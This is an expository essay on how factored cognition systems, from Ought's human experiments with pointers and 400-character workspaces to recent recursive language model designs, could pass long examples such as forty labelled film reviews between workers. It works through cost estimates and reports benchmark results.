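# Carrying Examples Through Size-Limited Messages and Pointers in Factored Cognition Experiments

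## Background: workers who see only a small part of a task

Factored cognition solves a task by splitting the thinking among many workers, each of whom sees only a small part of the task. The non-profit Ought ran experiments on this approach with human participants between 2018 and 2020. Each participant saw one small screen at a time and passed on results in short written messages. Ought wanted to know which kinds of hard thinking people can do this way, and it hoped that machine learning systems would eventually take over the participants' work.

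Examples are hard to send through such a system. Someone teaching what an admiring film review looks like will usually show several and let the learner pick up what they have in common. The learner needs to see each review whole and alongside the others, and a worker who may read only a few hundred characters can do neither without a way around the limit. Ought's progress reports from these years describe no experiment built to test the passing of examples. The evidence comes mainly from reading tasks where the meaning depended on a whole passage, so it applies to examples only by inference.

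### Questions, workspaces and trees

Work is divided into workspaces, each of which is the screen that one worker sees. A workspace holds a question, the worker's notes, any sub-questions she has asked with their answers, and finally her reply. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a 2018 review that draws mostly on Paul Christiano's ideas, gives a multiplication example. ("Capability amplification" means combining many calls on a limited worker into a system that can do more than the worker can.) The question is "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker asks "What is 300 * 5019?", and a second worker, who sees only that question, answers 1,505,700. A third worker gives her 250,950 for 50 × 5019. She asks a fourth for the sum 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019, gets 1,761,669, and copies it into her reply.

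Each of these helpers could have asked sub-questions, and so could their helpers. The questions would then form a tree, with the original at the root and smaller ones at each level below. A message is any text passed from one workspace to another, either a question or an answer. The worker who computes 300 × 5019 doesn't know whether the product is for a tax return or a school test, because nobody wrote that in the message. To stop the tree from growing forever, each workspace has a budget, and a worker who asks a sub-question gives the helper part of her own.

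A worker who waits for the answer to a sub-question gets extra time to think. The taxonomy considers several remedies and favours having a different person take over after each sub-question, with only the written workspace to go on. A worker may then stay for only one action. This matters a good deal for examples, because if she reads a review and writes nothing down, her successor starts without it.

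Ought built four apps along these lines:

- Mosaic is a web app for building trees of questions and answers, and Ought used it for its first experiments with several people at once.
- Patchwork is a command-line prototype in which a worker can ask a sub-question, rewrite her notes, open a hidden piece of text or reply.
- Affable, which succeeded Patchwork, is a command-line prototype in the programming language Haskell.
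- Relay drops the tree: participants work on one puzzle in sequence, ten minutes each, and leave notes for whoever comes next.

Ought's report of mid-2018 introduced Mosaic and Patchwork, and Ought's update of December 2018 added Affable and Relay.

### Why Ought isolated its workers

Someone who spends an afternoon on a problem builds up hunches, half-remembered facts and a feel for the material, and little of this appears in the answer. Ought wanted to record thinking in a form that a machine learning system could learn from, as a long list of pairs that each showed what a person had on the screen and what she did next. Such a pair is good training data only if the screen accounts for the action. If a worker draws on something she read in another workspace an hour earlier, the pair leaves out part of the reason for what she did. Ought therefore kept each worker to one small workspace for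 a short time, so that she could not build up knowledge that was missing from the record.

The documentation of Ought's *Patchwork* assumes that the worker is a pure function from contexts to actions, meaning that the same screen always leads to the same action. If that holds, the software can store each action and replay it whenever the same screen appears again. Derek Elkins, who wrote Affable, tried this on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. According to Ought, after he evaluated two small expressions, the stored actions were enough to evaluate all others automatically.

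People remember earlier tasks, so keeping them isolated took some effort. In one experiment, Ought (2020) asked judges to check a single step of an argument at a time, but it had too few participants to give every step to a newcomer. Some people judged several steps of the same argument and so knew more than their screen showed. Ought called this "information contamination", asked participants whether it had happened to them, and discarded their judgments if it had.

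The small screen serves the same purpose. The taxonomy would cap the visible part of any workspace at a fixed size so that the behaviour to be learned stays finite. The number of possible 400-character screens is enormous but finite.

Isolation makes examples hard to use because it removes unrecorded memory, including the judgment a person develops by studying forty cases. In 2018, Ought said that factored cognition was particularly challenging for problems that require concepts people learn over a long period, such as an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student reaches that exercise after doing dozens of easier ones, but a worker who hasn't done them has only what other workers can write down for her.

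### From producing answers to judging them

Until early 2019, Ought's experiments used factored generation, in which workers split up the work of producing an answer. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which experts who know the material produce the answers and workers split up the work of judging them. Ought's 2019 update gives the example question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" A participant in factored generation might have to list the nouns, while a participant in factored evaluation would get two candidate answers and have to choose the better one.

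Ought gave four reasons for the switch. First, there is little point in reproducing experts' ability through small steps when they can already answer a question well. Second, checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Third, factored generation had needed such large trees for any task of interest that Ought had begun to let well-informed participants fill in whole branches directly. Fourth, a judge's choice between two answers can serve as a reward for training a machine learning system, whereas demonstrations give the system something to copy but no measure of how bad a slightly different answer is.

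In the experiment, a judge is given a question about a text, such as what a reviewer on the music site Pitchfork thinks of an album. She may read at most 650 characters, which is less than the full review. Two experts have read all of it, and each offers an answer, but one of them is trying to trick her. She can ask the experts up to six questions before she decides. Each question starts another contest like this one, in which a different judge must choose between two answers, and so on until a judge can choose without asking anything. The experts cannot misquote the text, so judges can rely on quotations.

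In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, described an example based on the Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. Two experts disagree about whether the plan could have worked. One says the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says it would have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge has not read the article, so the two answers look equally plausible to her. She asks for the best argument on one side, learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete, and asks how strong that argument is. A few questions further down, another judge has to decide only whether the programme's makers doubted that pykrete would work at scale, using a quotation from each expert. The choice is easy because one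 of the quotations is about a small boat and the makers' doubts about a carrier.

Switching from factored generation to factored evaluation makes examples somewhat easier to handle. In factored generation, whoever labels a new film review must have learned from the earlier ones. In factored evaluation, an expert who has read them all can propose the label, and the judge only has to choose. But she still needs some idea of what makes a label right. If that standard exists only in the examples, some of it has to reach her, and she can read less than the expert could.

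### Limits on time and limits on text

Ought changed the limits as it went along. The word counts below are rough and assume six characters to a word, spaces included.

| When | Limit | Whom it bound | Material | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2018 | 90 seconds per workspace, as a rule | every worker | reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test | Ought, December 2018 |
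| End of 2018 (a proposal) | 400 characters read and written per workspace (about 65 words) | every worker | none yet | Ought, December 2018 |
| 2019 | 650 characters read (about 110 words) | the judge | album reviews | Ought, 2019 |
| 2020 | 200 characters of supporting quotation and 200 of opposing quotation (about 35 words each) | the judge of a single step | film reviews by Roger Ebert | Ought, 2020 |

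The 2020 limits varied slightly. Judges who weighed a claim using supporting subclaims but no supporting quotations saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 characters of opposing quotation. Some of the extra text came from a template and gave them no new information.

The move from time limits to character limits came out of seven one-hour sessions in late 2018, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Most sessions used time limits. Ought concluded that these forced participants to split up the work but also made them frantic, which might make the problems harder than necessary. Character limits, which let a worker think for as long as she likes about the small amount of text in front of her, looked more promising.

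A character limit also serves the purpose of isolation better than a time limit does, though Ought did not make this argument. A time limit restricts reading, thinking and typing together, and fast readers take in more than slow ones, so the record doesn't show exactly what a worker knew when she acted. With a character limit, the record shows exactly what she could have read.

The workspace that Ought came to prefer, which limits characters instead of time, is calmer but makes it harder to pass on a whole example. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a worker can read roughly 360 words, or a little over 2,000 characters, in 90 seconds. A fast skimmer might get through an entire film review in that time and come away with an impression of it. No one can do that under a 400-character limit, however fast they read.

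### Showing and telling

An example here is a case, such as a film review with its label or a mathematics problem with a worked solution, from which the receiver is left to draw the lesson. The sender could instead state the rule or describe what the cases have in common.

In *Show or Tell?* (2020), psychologists compared demonstration with verbal explanation after removing a critical piece of visual information, so that teacher and learner no longer saw the same thing. Explanation depended far more on what both could see. Demonstration was robust but unspecific, while explanation conveyed more precise information when it succeeded. The researchers suggest that demonstrating is fairly easy for the teacher but leaves the learner to work out the reason behind the act, whereas explaining is hard for the teacher, who has to guess what the learner is missing.

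Workers in factored cognition experiments share very little context by design, which, based on these findings, should make telling less effective. Their messages are also short, which makes showing harder. The comparison is loose, since the experiment removed part of a scene and did not limit length, but it gives a reason to doubt that descriptions can replace examples without losing anything.

Showing also differs from doing something while another person watches. In an experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, people moved over a field of coloured tiles, some of them safe. Participants who were trying to show the task visited a wider variety of tiles than those who only had to do it, and they retraced their steps more often, 1.38 times on average against 0.10. Both groups won the same rewards, and the extra moves were for the learner's benefit. A good teacher likewise picks examples with the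 learner in mind, and to pick well she has to know the whole collection. A worker who sees only one review cannot tell whether it is typical.

An example can get from one worker to the next in five ways, which people can also combine:

- Pointing: the sender passes a short label, such as #1, which stands for the text and which the receiver can pass on unread.
- Unpacking in pieces: several workers each open a part of the text and report on that part.
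- Quoting: the sender copies out a short passage word for word.
- Summarising: the sender replaces the example, or a whole set of examples, with a description.
- Exchange over several turns: the receiver asks follow-up questions, or the workers build up notes and habits that they share.

### Forty reviews and a forty-first

In an invented example, a skilled reader has labelled forty film reviews "admiring" or "not admiring". She left no written rule and can no longer answer questions. A group of workers must now label a forty-first review as she would have. Each worker can read at most 400 characters and write at most 400. Every review is 5,000 characters long, about the length Ought gives for a full review in its 2020 experiment.

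The forty reviews total 200,000 characters, 500 times the limit, so reading them all once would fill 500 workspaces and leave no room for a question in any of them. A single review is 12.5 times the limit. Comparing whole reviews requires a worker to see at least one old review next to the new one, which takes 10,000 characters, or 25 times the limit. If she instead looked at part of all forty at once, she would see only ten characters of each. Even the labels, twenty of each kind, would fill all 400 characters if written out in full without spaces between them.

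The workers read English and have their own idea of what admiration is, so they would probably label many reviews correctly without seeing any of the forty labelled ones. Those forty matter where the labeller's sense of "admiring" differs from the usual one. Perhaps she counted grudging respect as admiring, or withheld the label from reviews that praise only the lead actor. A worker cannot guess such habits from the word itself and has to learn them from the labelled reviews. Some habits may be noticeable only when a worker compares several reviews.

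## Pointers: passing a whole example without reading it

A worker limited to 400 characters can't copy out a 5,000-character review, but she can write "#7" and let the software supply the text. Ought calls such a label a pointer and introduces it in the taxonomy because some data is too large to include in a question. If every question had to carry its own data, nobody could ask a group of workers to sort a list of a million elements, because the list wouldn't fit on the first worker's screen.

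### Square brackets and numbered labels

A worker makes a pointer by putting part of her message in square brackets. In the multiplication example, she could ask for the product of 300 and 5019 and bracket each number separately. The software stores both numbers and shows the next worker only "What is #1 * #2?" That worker knows she is being asked for a product, but not which numbers to multiply.

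She can pass each label on unread or expand it. If she asks "Is #1 equal to 1?", whoever takes that question receives the same stored number behind a label. If she asks to view #2, 5019 appears on her screen. Passing on a label uses two characters, while expanding it uses as much of her reading allowance as the stored text is long. According to Ought's December 2018 update, *Foundations*, Ought at first asked people in its internal tests not to expand too many pointers, but later dropped the rule to make taking part simpler.

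Stored text can itself contain pointers, so a worker can read a long text one piece at a time. Programmers call this a linked list, in which each item holds some content and a pointer to the next item. Ought gives the example of a worker who has to summarise "the book #1". She views #1 and sees "Who is John Galt?", the first line of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, followed by the label #2 for the rest. Viewing #2 gives her the next sentence and the label #3, and so on. She can stop at any point and pass the rest of the chain to someone else. A page with arrows for turning forwards and backwards works in much the same way.

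Ought wants the content behind a pointer to stay fixed. If one worker could alter a stored review while others held its label, her edit would reach people with whom she had never exchanged a message, and it would be hard to say what she ought to do. With fixed content, one instruction covers everybody: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." ("Agent" here means a worker together with her workspace.)

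A pointer can also stand for a worker. The command "instantiate" returns @1, which stands for a helper who hasn't read anything yet. Suppose a worker asks @1 for the size of a football field. She gets back an area in square metres and a new pointer, @2, which stands for the same helper after this exchange. She can then ask @2 "What about a soccer field?", which would make little sense to @1, and get an answer and @3. All three pointers stay valid, so she can return to @2 later and ask something else. She can also put them into messages, for example to have @2 and @3 debate a question and return a list of their arguments.

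A pointer to someone who has read all forty reviews would be more useful than forty pointers to reviews, but this doesn't work with people because nobody can save a reader's state of mind and resume it twice. Ought would use the workspace in place of that state, so the pointer would lead only to the reader's notes.

### Forty labels for forty reviews

In Ought (2018), the transcript of a talk, Stuhlmüller gives two requests that can't be handled in plain text alone. One asks why the protagonist of a certain book crashed the car, and the book, which has to go with the question, is too large to send. The other asks for an inspiring essay about architecture, which would be too large to send back. Pointers solve both problems, so the group as a whole can handle material of any size, though the amount one person can see at a time doesn't change.

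For the forty labelled reviews, the gain looks large at first. The labels #1 to #40 take 150 characters with spaces, so a worker can name the whole collection in one message and still have 250 characters for her question. She can sort the labels into "admiring" and "not admiring" and send both lists along with #41, the new review. She can also ask another worker to put the same question to every review in turn, or to return the labels of those that praise only the lead actor. She can do all of this without reading any of the reviews.

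She can't say whether review #41 is admiring, though. She also can't choose a good example to send, because she doesn't know whether #7 is typical or odd. She leaves the reading to someone else with every question she passes down the tree, and no answer can depend on the reviews' contents until someone at the bottom opens one.

The character limit applies again when a worker opens a review. A 5,000-character review would have to be stored as a chain of at least thirteen pieces, so a worker who expands #7 sees only the first piece and a label for the rest. If she wants to compare #7 with #41, she can give each at most 200 characters, or 4 per cent of its length, and even that leaves no room for the question. She can pass on what she learns only by writing a message in her own words, quoting the review, or sending the same label she received.

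### Actions that fit any content

Ought points out that unopened pointers also greatly increase the work saved by replaying recorded actions. The question "What is the length of list #1?" looks the same whether #1 stands for three names or three million, so one recorded action can be reused for every list.

The taxonomy describes a worker who counts a list, #1, without seeing any of its elements or any number. She asks "Is #1 empty?" and gets the answer "No". She asks for everything after the list's first element and receives #2. She then asks for the length of #2 and receives #3, which she doesn't open. Finally, she asks "What is 1 + #3?", receives #4 and replies with #4. A second recording covers the empty list, where the answer to her first question is "Yes" and she replies 0. Together, the two recordings show the top level of a method for counting any list.

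Derek Elkins's test with Affable, where recordings of two evaluations automated all the rest, uses the same trick. In the lambda calculus, λx.x is a function that returns whatever it receives. Elkins first asked for the value of (λx.x)(λy.y), which applies that function to a copy of itself. He then asked about (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), where a function takes two inputs and returns the first. He worked out both answers in question-and-answer steps that followed a standard evaluation procedure, the CEK machine. According to Ought, other expressions then needed no further human work, including exponentiation on numbers encoded as functions, and infinite loops. Elkins checked this by displaying the recorded actions as program code and reading it.

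Ought doesn't explain why two expressions were enough, but the structure of the language may be the reason. Every expression is a variable, a function definition, or the application of one expression to another. The evaluator's next step depends on which of these it is evaluating, not on what the function is for. Two small expressions can cover every case, so further examples would add nothing new to record.

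Labelling a review is different because the worker has to read it. Her first action, "view #41", is reusable, since a worker would start the same way with any review. But the screen then shows text that no other review has, so the recording of her reply, "admiring", applies only to that screen. Forty recorded labellings would let the software label the same forty reviews again, but wouldn't help it label a forty-first.

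Ought describes a scheme, meta-execution, that hides even the words. A question becomes "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and word #2 becomes a first letter and some further letters. Workers decide what to do by asking about these parts. No one ever sees a whole sentence, so actions recorded on one text carry over to others. For a review, just uncovering every character once would take up to 5,000 expansions. The scheme also leaves open which questions about letters and words would be enough to notice grudging respect.

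As a more practical next step, Stuhlmüller wanted to train a machine learning system to predict what a worker would do on screens that nobody had seen before. It would have to know when to abstain, because even a low rate of wrong actions could cascade. It would also have to take over whole branches of the tree because, he said, automating 90 per cent of the actions isn't enough when a task needs exponentially many. For the reviews, this step would only move the problem to training, where the system would have to pick up the labeller's habits from examples.

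### Any program can run, but someone has to find it

With pointers and sub-questions together, a group of workers can carry out any computation. Ought sketches two arguments for this. The first compares the question-and-answer system to Scheme, a small programming language whose interpreter can be written in Scheme itself, a well-known textbook exercise. Workers could follow that interpreter's rules by asking each other questions, and so run any Scheme program. The second uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each worker performs one step, so she needs to see only the current square. The tape is a linked list with pointers in both directions, so the next worker can move left or right.

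This property, computational universality, means that if some program labels film reviews exactly as the skilled reader would have, a large enough group of people with 400-character screens can execute it. The tree may be enormous, but the answer will be right if nobody makes a mistake.

Stuhlmüller himself qualified this, saying that when the system fails on a problem, the reason is that it "can't come up with the program by composing short-term tasks". Elkins already knew the CEK machine, so he didn't have to discover how to evaluate lambda expressions. For the reviews, the program is the labeller's standard, which is recorded only in the forty labelled reviews. Universality implies that the workers could apply the standard once they had found it, but to find it they have to learn from the examples, which is the task they started with.

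Stuhlmüller said he was unsure how to do this for a concept that a student builds up over half a mathematics textbook. He tentatively suggested turning the relevant parts of the book into large nested structures of pointers that encode meaning, so that workers could later ask whether one proposition implies another. He acknowledged that this resembled the older, rule-based tradition in AI and said that Ought was trying to succeed where that tradition had failed. The advantage he claimed was that exponentially large computations were acceptable, because learned approximations that need little compute would eventually replace them.

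### Software agents that pass references

Engineers building on language models have since returned to pointers for practical reasons. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its context window and is measured in tokens of about four characters. An agent, here a model that works in steps and uses other software, can quickly fill that window with the output of a single command.

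*Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (Labate, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at IBM in which the model never sees large outputs. A wrapper around each tool stores any large result in memory and returns only its address. When the model passes that address to another tool, that tool's wrapper fetches the stored data and runs the tool. In the main test, the agent had to find molecules similar to a given one. The first tool produces a grid of 128 × 128 × 128 numbers, more than two million, and the second searches for similar grids. Without addresses, the agent failed as soon as the first result came back. With them, it finished in 34 seconds on average and used about 1,234 tokens, compared with an estimated 20.8 million if the grid had gone through the model.

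In a second test, the data were small enough to fit without pointers. The agent had to list the ingredients in a chemical safety sheet, and over 50 runs it used 842 tokens on average with pointers and 6,411 without, and took 11 seconds instead of 43. Both tasks suit pointers because the model never has to understand what it passes on. In the first, one tool makes the grid and another searches with it, and in the second, one tool extracts the text and another picks out the ingredients. A single agent also controls all the tools, so the tests don't show how well one agent can pass a pointer to another that must then make a judgment.

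Other agents show the model part of the text along with the address. In *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026), the software saves each command's full output to a file. If the output is longer than a set threshold, the model sees its beginning, its end, and a notice giving the full size and the location of the file, which it can search later. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) moves any output above 8,000 characters out of the model's view and reduces search results to little more than a count, such as 23 matches. With the 8,000-character rule, sessions typically ran 30 to 40 turns before the context window filled, up from 15 to 20.

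A 5,000-character film review falls below that threshold, but the model still wouldn't see the text if a command printed it. The agent shows command output verbatim only if it is 100 characters or shorter, and replaces longer output with a line count. That may be enough for a test run, but the model can't tell from it what makes a review admiring.

### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes the scheme closest to Ought's. The software loads the entire input, however long, as a variable in a running Python session. The main model starts with the variable's length, a short piece from its beginning and a description of how to reach the rest. It then writes code to work with the input. The code can print a stretch of the input, which amounts to expanding a pointer, or search it for a word. It can also cut the input into slices and send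 each one to another model with a question, which amounts to asking sub-questions. The results go into further variables, and the main model sees only a shortened version of whatever its code prints. When the model stores something in a variable named Final, the software returns that as the answer.

Zhang and colleagues call the variable a "symbolic handle". They vary the recursion depth, which is the number of levels of delegation allowed. At depth 0, the main model has the handle and its code but no helpers. At depth 1, it can send slices to helpers that read them directly. At depth 2 or more, a helper can receive its slice as a variable and call its own helpers, so it can pass text on without reading it.

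They tested the system on several kinds of task, and four of them separate the effect of moving text from the effect of reading it:

- BrowseComp-Plus asks questions whose answers lie in a few documents among 1,000, together 6 to 11 million tokens.
- CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about a large body of program code.
- OOLONG gives the model a long list of short questions. It has to work out what kind of thing each one asks for and then report on the totals, so nearly every line counts.
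- OOLONG-Pairs uses the same material, but the answer depends on nearly every pair of lines.

The table gives the scores, out of 100, for OpenAI's GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as helper.

| Set-up | BrowseComp-Plus | CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the model's window, where it fits | 0.0 | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Handle and code, no helpers (depth 0) | 88.0 | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
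| Helpers that read slices (depth 1) | 91.3 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Helpers with helpers (depth 3) | 92.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the input is far too long for the window, and a handle alone raises the score from 0 to 88. Helpers add little, because the model can read the right documents itself once it has found them. But OOLONG's input, about 131,000 tokens, fits in GPT-5's window, and the model did worse with a handle and no helpers than with all the text in view. Zhang and colleagues explain that without helpers the model has to rely on keyword rules for a task that requires understanding each line. When helpers read the slices, the score rises to 56.

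GPT-5 scored almost nothing on OOLONG-Pairs even with the whole text in view, so seeing everything at once isn't enough either. The gain seems to have come from using a program, which can go through thousands of pairs without missing any. A program can do this because the task states what to look for in a pair. The forty reviews come with no such statement, so even if a program lined up every pair of reviews, a reader would still have to notice what the admiring ones share.

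Like the review task, OOLONG requires reading every item for its meaning. But its categories have ordinary names, so a model can file a test item that asks for a language of the Sioux under "entity" without looking at any other item. OOLONG therefore tests whether a system reads everything, not whether it can learn an unwritten standard from many cases together.

### Tests in 2026

Later tests have found less benefit from sub-calls to helpers. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) retested the system at Apple in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, the CodeQA score rose from 20.0 when the model read the input directly to 53.8 with the handle alone and 59.8 with helpers added, so most of the gain came from moving the text out of the context window. With GPT-5, the system did better without helpers on two of three benchmarks. On OOLONG it scored 50.5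 without helpers and 53.0 with them, a much smaller gap than the 36 and 56 that Zhang and colleagues reported. OOLONG has only 50 tasks, so chance may explain part of the disagreement, but the new result weakens the claim that helpers are essential there.

When the input was well within the model's window, the recursive system often did worse than the model reading it directly. Across a broader set of tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues found that delegation helped most with structured material such as code and tables, and less with questions about dialogues and documents, where the answer depends on evidence from throughout the text. Learning a labeller's habits from forty reviews seems more like the dialogue and document questions.

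Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated parts of the original study with 20 items per condition and a single run. On a simple search for a phrase in a long text, both of his models scored 100 when they read the text directly. With the recursive system, DeepSeek v3.2 fell to 85 at depth 1 and 70 at depth 2, and the average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on its own and 60.0 with the system at depth 1. DeepSeek went from 0 to 42.1, which Wang counts as a success for the method. His own notes suggest that this improvement is exaggerated, because DeepSeek had found the answers when reading directly but scored 0 for putting them inside long explanations.

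A worker with unread pointers could easily repeat one of Wang's failures. The question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text, which were arbitrary numbers planted there for the test. At depth 2, DeepSeek answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. These are the magic numbers of nuclear physics, the counts of protons or neutrons that make an atomic nucleus especially stable. The model had access to the text but answered from general knowledge. A worker makes the same mistake if she labels review #41 by her own idea of admiration without opening #1 to #40 in her workspace, and her answer will often look reasonable.

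### Who writes the program

In a Recursive Language Model, the main model must decide for itself how to split the task, so the system tests Stuhlmüller's qualification. Zhang and colleagues found that the first attempt at splitting affects the final score, even though the model often recovers from a bad one. Sample runs shown in full in its instructions taught the model how to handle hidden text. They improved both the first attempt and the result, even when they had nothing to do with the task.

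Weaker models also fail at writing the program. Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and extra levels of helpers multiplied them. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Alizadeh and colleagues addressed this by sampling eight programs for each question, keeping those that led to the most common answer, and then choosing among them by how confident the model claimed to be and how briefly it had reasoned. This raised Qwen3-Coder's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 37.1 to 59.7 without changing the model or its access to the text.

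*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the code a model would write with a fixed set of operations that split a text, apply a question to each piece, filter the results and combine them. The model sees the first 500 characters, chooses the type of task from a menu, and then answers questions about pieces small enough to read. Everything else follows rules that don't depend on what the text is about. The design, which is also based on the lambda calculus, resembles Elkins's Affable. It beat the original system in 29 of 36 comparisons across nine models and four tasks, and was about four times as fast on average. For the small model Qwen3-8B on OOLONG, replacing the fixed operations with the model's own code cut the score from 48.3 to 24.1. The strongest models did better with their own code in six of their twelve comparisons. Three of those six were on CodeQA,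 where the models could invent ways of reading a program that the fixed operations don't offer.

Because the program is fixed, Roy and colleagues can calculate in advance how many model calls a text will take. If the text has length *n*, each step splits it into *k* parts, and the model reads pieces of at most *τ*, then the depth *d* is log*ₖ*(*n*/*τ*), rounded up, and the number of calls is *kᵈ* + 1. The forty reviews total 200,000 characters, so splitting in two at each step until the pieces are at most 400 characters gives a depth of 9 and takes 513 calls.

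They also derive a lower bound on accuracy that depends on how the answer is spread over the text. If the answer sits in one piece, the bound stays at the accuracy of a single reading, however long the text. If the answer is right only when every reading is right, the bound falls with each added piece. With 512 readings that are each 99 per cent reliable, it drops to 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6 per cent, even before any loss in combining them. Real systems do much better than this worst case, but examples are closer to the second case, because a lesson that exists only across forty reviews depends on many readings at once.

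The readers in these systems can take in far more text at once than Ought's participants could. Zhang and colleagues tell the main model that a helper can handle around 500,000 characters. The forty reviews come to 200,000, so a single helper could read all of them together with the new review. In a 400-character tree, a worker who follows the pointer can't read even one whole review, so several workers have to split it.

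## Unpacking an example in pieces

When a review is too long for one screen, software can split it into passages and show each one to a different worker with the same question. Each reader writes a short reply. Other workers, called mergers, each read a few replies and combine them into one, and merging continues until only one reply remains. No worker reads the whole review, although the readers together cover every sentence.

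Suppose the question is whether the reviewer admires the film. One reader gets a passage about the photography and replies "Praises the lighting, doesn't mention the story." Another gets part of the plot summary and replies "Describes a robbery, gives no opinion." The person who combines these replies hasn't seen either passage, and writes "Likes the lighting, no view of the story yet." Everyone above her knows that part of the review only through her sentence.

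### What the tree costs

So far, each worker in the running example could read 400 characters and write another 400. For a first estimate, suppose instead that a single 400-character limit covers everything on her screen, with 100 characters for the question, 200 for content and 100 for her reply. This split is illustrative and keeps the arithmetic simple. A 5,000-character review then needs 25 readers, who see 200 characters each. Each merging worker can combine two replies into one, so reducing 25 replies to one takes 24 of them. One review therefore takes 49 workspaces.

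Unpacking the forty labelled reviews and the new one takes 41 × 49 = 2,009 workspaces. At 90 seconds each, the usual limit in Ought's first group sessions, that is about 50 hours of work before anyone compares two reviews. One person reading the same 205,000 characters at 240 words a minute would finish in under two and a half hours.

In general, let a text have *L* characters, and let each workspace have room for *c* characters of content and a reply of *r* characters. The number of readers is *n* = *L*/*c*, rounded up. Each merger combines *k* = *c*/*r* replies, rounded down, and the whole tree takes

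*n* + (*n* − 1)/(*k* − 1)

workspaces, with the fraction rounded up. For several texts, multiply by their number. The tree only narrows if *k* is at least 2, so a merger can never write more than half as much as she reads. The earlier figure of 513 calls for the forty reviews, from the formula of Roy and colleagues, is lower because their pieces fill all 400 characters and a program does the merging.

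The total depends heavily on the assumptions. Every row below sets aside 100 characters for the question.

| Illustrative assumption | Workspaces per review | Workspaces for 41 reviews | Hours at 90 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 characters for reading and writing together, replies of 100 | 49 | 2,009 | 50 |
| 400 characters for reading alone, replies of 100 | 25 | 1,025 | 26 |
| 400 characters for reading alone, replies of 150 | 33 | 1,353 | 34 |
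| 650 characters for reading alone, replies of 100 | 13 | 533 | 13 |

Longer replies carry more of the review up the tree, but fewer of them fit on a merger's screen, so the tree in row three is about a third larger than the one in row two.

The fifty hours of work can be done in parallel. The tree for one review has one round of reading and five of merging, so with enough people all 41 reviews would be done in nine minutes, though the first round would need 1,025 readers at once. Ten people would take about five hours.

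Ought concluded in *What we do and why* (2019) that even skilled, well-trained participants sometimes misread a question or a text. It began looking into ensembling, in which several people do the same sub-task and vote on the answer. Using three people per workspace would raise the 50 hours to 150.

### Seven sessions on SAT questions

Ought learned how much time real trees take from seven one-hour Mosaic sessions in late 2018. Participants spent about 50 hours in total, including time discussing strategy and giving feedback. In six of the seven sessions, they worked on SAT reading comprehension questions.

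In the second session, participants worked on five SAT questions, each of which grew into a tree. A scheduler in the software chose which workspace each person saw. It kept two people from working on the same one, spread the work evenly over the five questions, and held back each question until its sub-questions had answers. Ought had expected a human manager to assign the work, but the job was harder than it had thought.

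Reading questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least 1 to 2 hours in a tree. Since a session lasted only an hour, participants finished just a few of the questions they attempted. Ought doesn't say whether the 1 to 2 hours are elapsed time or the participants' combined working time, but it attributes the unfinished questions to the one-hour limit, which suggests elapsed time. In that case, total labour may have increased by more than the roughly twelvefold increase in time, because several people were working in parallel.

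To Ought, factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It felt confident that participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. But it also noted that participants had needed several rounds of practice on one specific kind of problem to get this far, and it thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of factored cognition. It called the sessions exploratory because they were meant to improve its apps, strategies and choice of questions, not to provide substantial evidence for or against the approach. It expected this to remain true for at least a few more months.

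The comparison with a single reader also mixes the effect of isolating workers with the effect of writing out the breakdown. In its mid-2018 update, Ought (2018) planned a test with about five people to learn how much harder it is to break a problem down when each worker is isolated than when one person does the whole breakdown alone. That person would also have had to write out all the sub-questions, so the test would have measured the effect of isolation separately. The 5 to 10 minutes in the later report are for someone who simply reads the passage and answers. Some of the slowdown must therefore come from typing questions and replies, which even a worker with a perfect memory of the passage would have to do.

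SAT questions have another weakness as a test of reading in pieces. Katz and colleagues reported in the early 1990s that test takers could answer many of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing the passage. They defended this finding against Freedle and Kostin's objections in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. People who did well without the passage also tended to do well with it. The test has changed since then, but the same problem could affect Ought's sessions. A tree may return the right answer because its workers pieced the passage together or because they picked the option that sounded most plausible.

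### Oracles

Ought responded to the slow trees by adding oracles to Mosaic. An oracle is a participant with an unlimited budget and full background information who answers a sub-question directly, so a single answer could replace a whole branch of the tree. Ought gave oracles the sub-questions that would teach it least, those where splitting would obviously work, and left the more interesting ones to ordinary participants.

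In the film-review task, an oracle who has read all forty labelled reviews could describe the labeller's standard. That would save 1,960 of the 2,009 workspaces and leave the group one new review to read, but the experiment would no longer test whether workers can learn the standard from the examples. Alternatively, forty-one oracles could each read one review and answer questions about it. This would replace nearly all the reading, and the other workers would still have to find out what the admiring reviews have in common. These oracles would be deliberately weaker than Ought's, since an oracle with full background information might reveal the standard in her answers.

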